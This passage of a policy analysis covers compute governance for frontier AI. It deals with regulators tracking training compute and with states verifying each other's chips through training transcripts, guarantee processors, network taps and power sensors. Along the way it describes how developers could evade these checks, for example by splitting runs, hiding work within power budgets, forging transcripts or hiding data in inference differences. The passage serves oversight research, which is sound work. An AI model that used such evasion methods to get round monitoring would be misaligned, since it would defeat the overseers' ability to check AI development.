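Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If providers had to report customers who reached a tenth of the EU threshold, the developer would need more than 60 providers to avoid being reported. But a customer renting about 325 H100s for 90 days would also reach a tenth of the threshold, which is 700,000 H100-hours. The reports would therefore include many start-ups and research groups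 that were far below the full threshold.

The regulator would also have to combine the reports for all customers with the same real owner, since a developer could use front companies to hide its identity, as smugglers do. Checks on customers' identities therefore matter more here than a better counter. Splitting the run would also restrict the developer to low-communication training.

### Compute spent after the main run

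Developers now do much of their work after the initial training. They fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. The EU and all three states count this compute toward their thresholds. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its initial training would pass the American threshold after another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

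The 6*PD* formula can miss a large part of this work. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the data is not public, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. For samples of equal length, generating 100 takes about 200 units of computation, at two operations per parameter per token, and training on 10 takes 60, at six operations. A developer who reported only the training computation would leave out more than three-quarters of the total.

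Generating samples also looks much like serving customers. A classifier that recognises only conventional training might miss it, and a chip counter would show the operations but not their purpose. The regulator would have to check whether the developer trained on the outputs, in which case the work counts as training, or sent them to customers, in which case it was ordinary use of the model.

The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A developer could therefore lower its official compute total by publishing the data, although competitors could then use it too.

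Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains a model and another improves it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider takes on the duties for such models, including notification. That company may know little about the first developer's chips, so the model needs to come with a record of the total compute used in its original training.

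### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below every threshold discussed here, even if training the larger model took 10^26 FLOP.

In distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but counts the compute used to generate non-public data for the student. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, regardless of how much compute the distilled models themselves used, but the legislature removed that provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

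For distilled models, the regulator needs test results more than chip data. Better measurement of compute can't solve this problem, because the student's total really is small. Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would subject a weak student of a powerful teacher to the same rules as the teacher. The EU has a better alternative, which is to designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do or how widely people use it.

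### A licence that could stop a run

Some proposals would go beyond reporting and require permission before a large run. The regulator would then need a forecast before training, measurements during the run and a way to stop it.

The forecast is the easiest part, since developers already make one to plan their spending. But the most reliable estimate is available no more than two weeks before training, which leaves little time for a review. An application one to three months ahead would give the regulator more time but a less certain estimate. The model also wouldn't exist yet, so the decision would have to depend on the developer's plans, safeguards and experience with similar models. Erben and colleagues mention one possible test, asking the developer to predict the model's results from early evaluations and then checking the predictions.

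During the run, the regulator would need frequent readings. A site with a capacity of 160,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reaches 10^26 in 18 days. With weekly reports, it could overshoot a limit by almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP before the regulator noticed. Cloud bills and annual audits would be far too slow, so attested operation counters would be most useful at this stage.

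A regulator might not need special hardware to stop a training run. It could order the developer or its cloud provider to shut the run down, and most companies would obey because the courts have jurisdiction over their managers and property. Hardware enforcement would matter mainly if a few days of defiance could do serious harm.

Ansari describes a proposal to give chips a FLOP cap that halts them automatically. The cap would have to apply to the whole run. If a regulator divided 10^26 FLOP equally among 20,000 chips, each could perform 5 × 10^21, but a developer who used 40,000 chips could double the total without any chip exceeding its cap. Enforcing a cap on the whole run would require identifying which chips were working together, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between chips could help with this. Regulators could also refuse to renew the operating licences proposed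 for export control, with the same risk of stopping lawful work by mistake.

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a developer whose chips were halted could resume from the last copy on other machines. An order to stop would have to cover the saved copies too, and inspectors would have to check what became of them.

### Objections to continuous monitoring

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would do the monitoring, how they would protect the information, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or trade secrets. They compare the problem to the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before the court heard the dispute, which left the legal question open. A company ordered to add monitoring firmware might raise similar objections.

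They propose collecting very little, such as snapshots of a model's parameters or whether a run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. The law may already require the developer to disclose whether a run has passed a threshold. The parameters reveal far more, because they are the model itself, and a thief who took them could run it. To enforce current laws, a regulator needs to know whether a run has passed the threshold but has little reason to collect the parameters.

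CNAS argues that chip-based verification doesn't require secret monitoring or back doors, because the chip's user would make a claim and the hardware would let someone else check it. This addresses the concern about hidden access, but even a series of totals can reveal business secrets. Daily totals would show when a company started a major run, how large it was and whether it had stopped early, all of which would be useful to competitors and investors. A single signed total at the end of training would reveal much less and usually be enough for a reporting law.

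Existing laws also offer ways to protect what inspectors see. The Illinois Senate's text lets developers require on-site review and restrict auditors from copying material or taking notes, and it exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but some risk remains, especially if one agency holds detailed records from every leading developer.

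Cloud monitoring can also reduce the privacy of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. A high reporting threshold and a ban on using the records for other purposes would limit that danger. But a high threshold also makes it easier to split a run to avoid reporting, so legislators have to decide how many ordinary customers they are willing to monitor to catch a developer hiding a run.

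## How could rival states check each other's declared chips?

No states have yet agreed on a limit on AI computation that inspectors could verify. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. According to the US Treasury Secretary, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Also in November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI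 and independent checks.

Researchers have gone much further than the diplomats. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for governing AI internationally. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, four would monitor chips with separate devices, and three would have a verifier re-run some of the declared work.

### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims about large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months:

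- The declared uses are accurate. If a developer says it trained a model with certain data and code, it did.
- The declared uses have the required properties. For example, the model passed an agreed safety test, or the training data contained nothing the treaty bans.
- No large use of the declared clusters is missing from the declarations.
- No large undeclared clusters exist.

A state that wanted to cheat would target whichever claim the verifier checks least well. Perfect records of one training run are of little use if nobody notices that the same chips trained a second model at night. Evidence for the first three claims can come from the declared chips and the people who run them, but the fourth needs evidence from outside the declared sites, such as sales records and satellite images.

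### One cluster from start to finish

Suppose a treaty requires approval for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and one state declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s. For a 90-day period, the operator reports a single large run that used all the chips for 75 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes most of the procedure a rival state might follow to check these claims.

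First, the operator registers every chip's serial number, and the two sides seal the servers. Inspectors later choose chips at random and check that each serial number matches the register, that the operator still has the chip, and that nobody has tampered with it. An operator who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building can take out the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. Inspections need many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring, as Ansari points out, but cameras could fill some of the gaps. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the IAEA, which collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors.

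During the run, each chip holds some of the model's parameters, or weights. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip's work, copies those weights to the operator's storage and calculates a hash of them. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding another file with that hash is practically impossible. The chip either stores the hash in protected memory or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The weights stay with the operator.

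Shavit's example assumes each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. The 20,000 chips would together take 2,000 snapshots a day, or one every 43 seconds. If each snapshot paused the whole cluster for a second, the run would lose about 2 per cent of its time. The firmware could take fewer snapshots in a run this large, because one good snapshot from any of the chips can be enough to identify the run.

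The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains everything needed to repeat the run:

- the settings, including the random seed that determined the model's starting weights
- the training data, in the order the model received it
- checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

At first, the verifier receives only hashes of these records, which reveal nothing useful about the model but commit the developer to one account of the run. If the developer changes a file after learning which part the verifier wants to examine, the file will no longer match its hash. Shavit suggests that the developer also commit to the settings and data before training starts, when the developer can't yet know what weights the chips will record.

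### Re-running selected segments

Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only short segments. It chooses two neighbouring checkpoints, *W*₁ and *W*₂, loads the first into a separate cluster and trains on the same data for the same number of steps. This produces a new set of weights, *W*₂′. The segment passes if

‖*W*₂ − *W*₂′‖ < *ε*,

which means that the distance between the two sets of weights is less than a small tolerance, *ε*. The verifier can't demand an exact match. Chips round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences grow with each step.

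If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, the 75-day run would have 1,800 segments. Re-running 18 of them would take 1 per cent of the original computation, or about 15 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one. The developer would also have to store every checkpoint until the verifier had finished. At 6 terabytes each, which is plausible for a model with 500 billion parameters, the checkpoints would take up about 11 petabytes.

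The verifier also has to link the transcript to the chips. Otherwise, the developer could submit genuine records of a harmless run that took place somewhere else. For each snapshot the verifier examines, the developer must produce the stored weights, which have to match the chip's hash and fit the transcript at that point in the run.

All this happens in what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, which has no connection to the outside world. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the developer's state guards the exits. Large files can go in, but only a tiny amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail", can come out. The room may need shielding against radio signals, and guards would check that nobody leaves with a storage device. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open challenge.

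The same cluster can check the second claim, about the model's properties. Once the verifier is confident that the transcript is genuine, the cluster can add up the training compute, search the data for banned material, or test the finished model for dangerous abilities. The verifier needs to learn only the results.

### Accounting for the remaining hours

A genuine transcript shows what the chips did during the declared run, but not what else they did. Compute accounting matches the chips and their running time against all the declared workloads. The example cluster has 43.2 million chip-hours to account for over the 90 days, and the records might look like this:

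| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 36.0 |
| Smaller experiments | 3.0 |
| Serving customers | 2.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.2 |
| Unexplained | 1.0 |
| Total | 43.2 |

Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in the unexplained hours. That is far below the treaty's limit, so the verifier might only ask for an explanation. The verifier would be more concerned if the same gap appeared every quarter, because a developer can save a model and continue training it later.

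A chip could do undeclared work during an hour assigned to a declared job, so besides matching the hours, the verifier has to judge how much computation the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for jobs that ran more slowly than necessary, chips that used more power than their work required, and electrical patterns that don't fit the declaration. All three methods have a margin of error, so small undeclared uses may go undetected.

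### What remains unproven about transcripts

The whole procedure depends on transcripts being hard to forge. Shavit adapted the idea from proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model. In the usual ownership dispute, a thief has the finished model but not its training records, whereas the possible forger under a treaty is the developer, who has the real records and thousands of chips and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run.

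Shavit calls a protocol *J*-efficient and *F*-hard if the verifier can check a transcript in at most time *J* and forging one that is likely to pass takes at least time *F*. He wants *J* to be small and *F* to be so large that forgery isn't worthwhile, but he did not offer a protocol with proven values for either. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed as an open problem how to detect data and code designed to fool the re-runs.

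Another gap is that a snapshot contains only one chip's portion of the weights. Shavit gives an intuitive argument, but no proof, that inventing a false model around that portion would be about as hard as forging a whole transcript. The firmware must also find the weights in the chip's memory, and different programs store them in different places. Many of these chips also do work such as climate modelling, which has no weights to record. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell such work from AI training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and those chips would need another form of monitoring.

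The verifier does have one important advantage, because the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests. Shavit compares this to the IAEA, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A good chance of getting caught may deter a state that wants to remain in the treaty, even if nobody can prove that forgery is impossible. Transcripts are therefore useful evidence for a first treaty, but they should not be the only evidence.

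### Where the evidence can come from

Shavit's snapshots come from the chip itself. A verifier could also place a separate processor next to each chip, or measure the data centre's network traffic and power use.

| Source | What it can show | Secrets at risk | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own attestation | The code, data and model on each chip | Few, if only signed results leave the chip | The chip's design, manufacture and firmware | Little extra hardware, unless insecure chips need replacing | Startup checks on sale; complete records of work need research |
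| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Data entering and leaving each chip or server | Few while the enclosure is secure | The processor, its rules and the enclosure | One device per chip or server, and probably redesigned links | No working prototype |
| Network tap at the edge of the site | All data entering or leaving by cable | None from the hashes; more when the verifier asks for the data | No shared processor, but close physical control of the site | A few devices per site, plus storage | Software simulation |
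| Power or current sensor | Roughly how much work ran, or whether it resembles the declared work | Some clues about the model's design | The sensor, its seal and the measurements used for comparison | Simple sensors, perhaps one per chip | Laboratory tests on single GPUs |

### Evidence from the chip itself

A chip can provide the most detailed evidence because it has direct access to the code and data. Baker and colleagues describe a design in which the chip signs a certificate for each job, confirming, for example, that a certain program and dataset produced a certain model. Developers have released a limited open-source version. The UK AI Security Institute has also used existing confidential computing in a pilot to run private safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit. These projects support the first two claims, that a declaration is accurate and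 that a model has the required properties.

The third claim is harder to check, because a set of genuine certificates doesn't show that the chip did nothing else. The firmware would have to prevent the owner from running a job without producing a certificate, and from deleting a certificate afterwards. Baker and colleagues outline how a secure boot process that the owner can't turn off could do this. The process would have to work on all 20,000 chips in the example, even though the owner has physical access to them and the rival state may not trust the company that made them.

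### A separate guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put a guarantee processor between the AI chip and its connections, and enclose the chip and processor in a tamper-proof case. The processor could compare the data passing through it with the operator's declaration and send the verifier only a short signed result. Some versions would also block work that breaks the rules, so they could enforce a treaty as well as verify compliance.

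The main benefit of a separate guarantee processor is that the security hardware doesn't have to be part of a fast, complicated AI chip. The two states could agree on a simple, open design for the processor and have it made by a supplier they both accept. If someone found a flaw, the states could replace the processor without discarding the AI chip.

Speed is the main engineering difficulty. A Rubin GPU can exchange data with the rest of its rack more than a hundred times faster than a 100-gigabit internet link. Recording a random sample would reduce the load, but the recording device would still need access to the connection. Baker and colleagues warn that the hardware for these links is often proprietary or built into the same package as the AI chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. On encrypted links, the device would also need the key.

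A device on each server or rack would be easier to fit than one on each chip, but it would miss the traffic inside that server or rack. The example cluster would need 2,500 devices if each covered an eight-chip server, and 20,000 if each covered one chip. Monitoring every data-centre AI chip in the world would take millions of devices. Some of the parts are in development, such as the tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware that the company TamperSec is working on. But Ansari's April 2026 rating of guarantee processors implies that nobody had a working prototype at the time.

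### Taps on the network

A much smaller number of devices could monitor the connections between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would work as follows:

1. All cables into and out of the data centre pass through the gateway.
2. The gateway removes details from the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as irregular timing.
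3. A processor calculates hashes of the remaining data and sends them to the verifier.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

The two states don't have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The operator can then check that the gateway sent only correct hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides help generate them, so neither can choose the result.

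The tap can't detect undeclared work inside the data centre. It makes the results hard to take out, but only if the data centre has no other connection and the state can't carry a model out on a storage device. The tap is therefore less useful against a military that could use a model inside the same building than against a company that trains models to sell online.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation of part of the design handled about 39 megabits per second, around 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, but they point out that existing hardware already performs similar tasks at full speed. Building the device therefore looks like an engineering project with mostly familiar parts, though nobody has tested the complete device against a determined attacker.

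### Measurements of power

Power sensors are appealing because a verifier can add them to old chips and read them without relying on the operator's software. They can help the verifier determine whether the chips are doing the declared kind of work and how much of it they are doing.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the first on an Nvidia H200. He clamped a sensor around one of the GPU's power cables and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He then fitted a statistical model to examples of the declared work, which was answering queries and sitting idle. None of the examples came from AI training. The model was designed to raise an alarm when the current no longer resembled the pattern for declared work.

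Kimpson tested a detector that flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he ran it continuously for a day, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but even that low rate would be a problem in a large cluster. If every chip in the example produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 2,300 an hour. It would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for cases where many chips raise alarms at the same time. That might work well for large training runs, since they use thousands of chips at once.

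The test was also small. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and no operator adjusted the disguises to defeat the detector. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the detector may raise constant alarms, which at least alert the verifier to a problem. If an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends periodically testing the detector with known training, but this doesn't expose every bad recording, so inspectors would need to control the chips while they make the recording.

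Other researchers have used labelled examples to teach detectors to recognise training. Kimpson cites two studies from 2026 that reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, one of them across nine types of GPU. Their detectors did much worse against some disguises that were not in the labelled examples. Comparing what a chip does with its declared work seems more promising for a treaty, because the verifier doesn't have to predict how the operator will cheat.

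### How much work a power meter can account for

The second question, how much work ran, is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the energy a chip uses over a period:

*E* = *aD* + *bH* + *O*

The total energy is *E* = *aD* + *bH* + *O*, where *D* is the number of declared operations, *H* is the number of hidden ones, *a* and *b* are the energy per declared and hidden operation, and *O* is the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. If the verifier knew all the other quantities, it could calculate *H*. But *a*, *b* and *O* vary with the number format, the data, the voltage and the state of the chip, none of which a power meter can detect. The verifier has to allow for the full range of energy use that honest work could produce, and the energy used by hidden work can fit inside that range.

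On Nvidia A100 chips, a meter combined with a check of the declared number format could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to the chip's entire declared capacity. This is an upper limit, and no single way of cheating may be able to reach it. But the researchers did construct runs that hid a substantial amount of work while using the same energy as honest runs.

Re-running the declared work makes the meter much more useful, because it shows how much energy the work should have taken. It also confirms that the work took place, which the meter alone can't do. With re-running, the limit on hidden work fell to about a third of the chip's capacity. With further assumptions about the chip's state and the kind of work a cheat would want to hide, it fell to about 6 per cent. Both figures assume that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. No method of checking that is ready for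 use, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually work.

Even 6 per cent of a large cluster's computation is a lot. The example cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at peak speed, and 6 per cent of that is about 9 × 10^24, almost enough to reach the EU threshold. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and do not claim that their result applies to a whole data centre, where shared cooling and power supplies would complicate the calculation. For now, a power meter is best used to support other evidence.

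Sensors can also reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a GPU's magnetic signals. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend simple sensors with open designs that both states have examined, along with physical limits on what the devices can transmit. The operator would also want to take some of the sensors apart to check for extra components.

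### Why inference is harder to check

A long training run is well suited to verification because each checkpoint depends on the one before, the developer can choose the data in advance, and thousands of chips work on the same task for weeks. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, has none of these advantages.

Because a model's weights don't change during inference, a snapshot can show which model was on the chip, but not how many queries it answered or what they were about. The verifier has to deal with millions of short, unrelated jobs rather than one continuous record. Many contain customers' private messages, which the operator would have to store in case the verifier selected them. Demand also varies through the day, and chips that generate text often run far below their peak speed while they wait for data from memory. Both make it harder to estimate how much spare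 capacity the operator had.

Replaying a query may also produce a different answer. A server usually processes many customers' queries together, and the size of the group can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can lead the model to choose a different word, which may change the rest of the answer. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, an operator could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their network design.

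This problem may be solvable, because inference can already be repeated exactly with the same hardware, software and group size. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described open-source software that gives the same results whatever the group size, apparently with little loss of speed. The operator would still have to record the software version, the random seeds and how it divided the work among chips. A treaty could require these records from the start, which would be easier than reconstructing them later.

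### Why reinforcement learning is harder still

Reinforcement learning combines the problems of training and inference, because the model's own scored attempts at tasks become its training data. That data doesn't exist before the run, so the developer can't commit to it in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his method of advance commitment to this kind of training.

The developer could instead commit to each batch of attempts before using it to adjust the weights. This would prevent the developer from inventing the data after the run, but wouldn't prove that the declared model had generated the data. The verifier would also have to replay some of the attempts and rerun the program that scored them. If the model had searched the web or used other outside tools, the developer would need to save the tools' responses, since they might be different during the replay.

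Generating the attempts can also take most of the computation. In the earlier example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, a verifier who re-ran only the weight updates would check less than a quarter of the work. A sensor could correctly identify the rest as inference without revealing that the developer was using it for training.

A treaty could make the checks easier by restricting what some chips can do. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow limits on calculation speed and on the links between chips, to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. It would also allow limits on number formats, to separate AI from other work. A data centre under these limits could still generate attempts for a training run elsewhere to learn from, but a network tap would record the attempts as they left. Where no method gives enough assurance, Koopmanschap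 and Barten would have the operator turn the chips off and let the verifier continuously monitor that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking any workload, but the operator loses the use of them.

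## How can a state trust a feature its rival built?

Every method of checking declared chips depends on a device that somebody has to build, such as a security processor, a network gateway or a power sensor. When the two states are rivals, the inspected state fears that the device spies on its data centres or can switch off its chips, while the inspecting state fears that the other side has altered the device to give false evidence.

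An exporter acting alone only has to solve the second problem. The United States can make a location check a condition of sale without convincing China that the check is harmless, whereas a treaty would need China's consent. If a suspicious buyer refuses the chip, the exporter loses a sale, but the rule still applies to everyone who buys.

The fears also depend on who designed the chip. The most important Chinese case is Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's.

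| Chips under inspection | What the inspected state fears | What the inspecting state fears |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | Hidden functions in an American design, and foreign monitoring equipment | Alterations after the sale |
| Huawei chips in China | Foreign monitoring equipment | A Chinese design that gives false evidence, and later alterations |
| Nvidia chips in the United States | Foreign monitoring equipment | An American design that gives false evidence, and later alterations |

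### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a system. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, for China to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration had recently lifted an effective ban on its sale.

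The regulator's reasons, as quoted by TRT World (2025), were that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It also asked Nvidia to submit supporting evidence, according to Xinhua (2025).

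American lawmakers had indeed said such things. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed. Foster was also planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. A tracking system could use a signing key, but the key alone cannot track a chip. The regulator published no test in which an H20 reported its position or obeyed a remote command to stop.

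Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reported. The following week, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such features would help hackers. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US National Security Agency project that encrypted messages but let the government read them using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, and users doubted its security because the government had access.

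Part of Nvidia's argument is about secret controls, so it doesn't apply to a feature that two states have openly agreed on. Its warning about single points of failure still applies, because anyone who stole the means to switch off a country's chips could use it.

A denial from Nvidia could not have settled the matter. Chinese engineers can take an H20 apart, but they have little to compare the chip with because Nvidia has not published the full design. A firmware update could also add a shutdown function to a chip that has none today.

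An owner who distrusts an update can refuse it. Under the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, a chip that missed its regular update would stop working, so the owner could not refuse an update and keep using the chip. Whoever signed the updates could also stop the chips by withholding updates, unless the two states shared control of the signing keys.

### What China did next

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance against using the chip was strongest for work related to government or national security.

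Beijing has since been cautious about the more powerful H200 as well. In July 2026 it was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in AI training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In November, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were idle in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland.

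Fear of backdoors is probably only part of the explanation. The special warning about government work fits a security concern, but the import limits also protect the market for Chinese chips. A treaty negotiator may therefore face security objections that are partly commercial, and a hardware audit would not remove them.

Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and said that the software could not change a GPU's settings. The company has published the source code of the program that runs on customers' machines, so customers can check what it collects, but they can't inspect the firmware in the same way.

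A year later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the service to help detect and prevent smuggling. The two descriptions are compatible, but a suspicious customer will notice that a maintenance tool is now also used for enforcement.

### Chinese objections to American conditions

In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures to the US defence bill, calling American chip restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese analysts have also objected on grounds of sovereignty.

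Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, examines a draft American rule that leaked to the press and which the administration withdrew in March 2026. As they describe it, a company that wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to disclose its data centre's purpose, its tenants and the architecture of its models. American officials might also have claimed the right to inspect the servers and their logs. Yao and Li call this "one-way transparency" and warn that such data centres would become something like American enclaves on foreign soil.

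They object to location checks for a similar reason. Under the Chip Security Act, they argue, American regulators could see where a European or Asian research institute keeps its chips and whether the chips are working. They also doubt that the checks would achieve much, because chips can be rented remotely.

Most of the examples come from Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and the draft rule never took effect, so the analysis is better evidence of what Chinese experts object to than of what Washington demands. A treaty could answer the complaint about one-way transparency by giving Chinese inspectors the same access to American data centres, though both governments might object to having a rival's officials inside their data centres.

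### Open designs

Hidden functions are harder to include in a device if its owner can read the full design. Petrie and colleagues would open the whole design of their guarantee processor to inspection. To reassure owners, they would also separate the guarantee processor from the enclosure's tamper response, which could destroy the AI chip, so that nobody could trigger that response remotely.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough for a treaty. Manufacturers hurry to release new chips, and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. Security features are also often tied closely to the rest of a proprietary chip, which makes it hard for governments to require other manufacturers to copy them. A better starting point might be open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which develop roots of trust, and seL4, a small operating-system core.

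A published design can still contain a weakness that only its author understands. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Engineers from rival states could make such a weakness harder to hide by designing the feature together and justifying each choice to one another.

The states could probably adapt an existing design for the processor's logic and software and verify it mathematically. The enclosure is harder to verify because no comparable method can prove that a seal or tamper sensor has no weakness. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the states may need to design a new enclosure together.

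An open guarantee processor would leave the AI chip as secret as before. Because all data has to pass through the processor, it could block an obvious command to a hidden switch in the AI chip, but someone could disguise the command as ordinary data.

### Joint checks at the factory

The inspected state also needs to know that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the member states or both supervise production of the guarantee processors:

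- Manufacturing machines would make only the approved design unless a representative of the body authorised another one.
- Cameras and observers, perhaps one from each bloc, would watch every facility at all times.
- A random draw would decide which independent testing facility each processor went to.
- The devices would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.

They would also check staff for links to intelligence agencies. No single measure has to be perfect, because a saboteur would have to get past all of them.

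These checks suit a small security processor better than a leading AI chip. An observer who knows enough to notice an unauthorised change at an advanced factory would also learn trade secrets that a rival wants. Beijing might distrust a factory in Taiwan, and Washington might distrust one in China. A simple processor doesn't need the most advanced production line, so the states would have a wider choice of countries to make it in. Supervision would still give no assurance about chips made before it began.

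### Destroying a random sample

Aarne and Petrie propose tests that would destroy many of the devices in the factory sample of 1 in 1,000. The testers would feed each device unusual inputs, try to break into it to see whether it disables itself, and compare detailed photographs of its circuits with the approved design. If the device includes a $30,000 AI chip, destroying 1 in 1,000 would add only about $30 to the cost of each one sold, not counting the laboratory work.

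Sampling is much better at finding a widespread defect than a rare one. Suppose an inspected state fears that its rival has hidden an off-switch in 1 per cent of a million chips. If it is right, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with the switch. The inspecting state may fear instead that someone has altered just 100 of the million. In that case, the same sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including an altered chip.

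An off-switch that could cripple a country's AI industry would have to be in a large share of its chips, so the sample would very probably include chips that have it. The testers would still have to recognise it. If the switch responded only to a secret 128-bit number, testers trying a billion numbers a second would need more than 10^21 years on average to find the right one. They would instead have to find the circuit itself, which is a huge task in an H100 with 80 billion transistors and nearly hopeless without the design. Random testing therefore works best when the design is open and the device is simple.

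Spying might require only a few compromised chips in the right building, but if devices were distributed to customers at random, a saboteur at the factory would find it hard to control where those chips went.

### Two devices, one from each side

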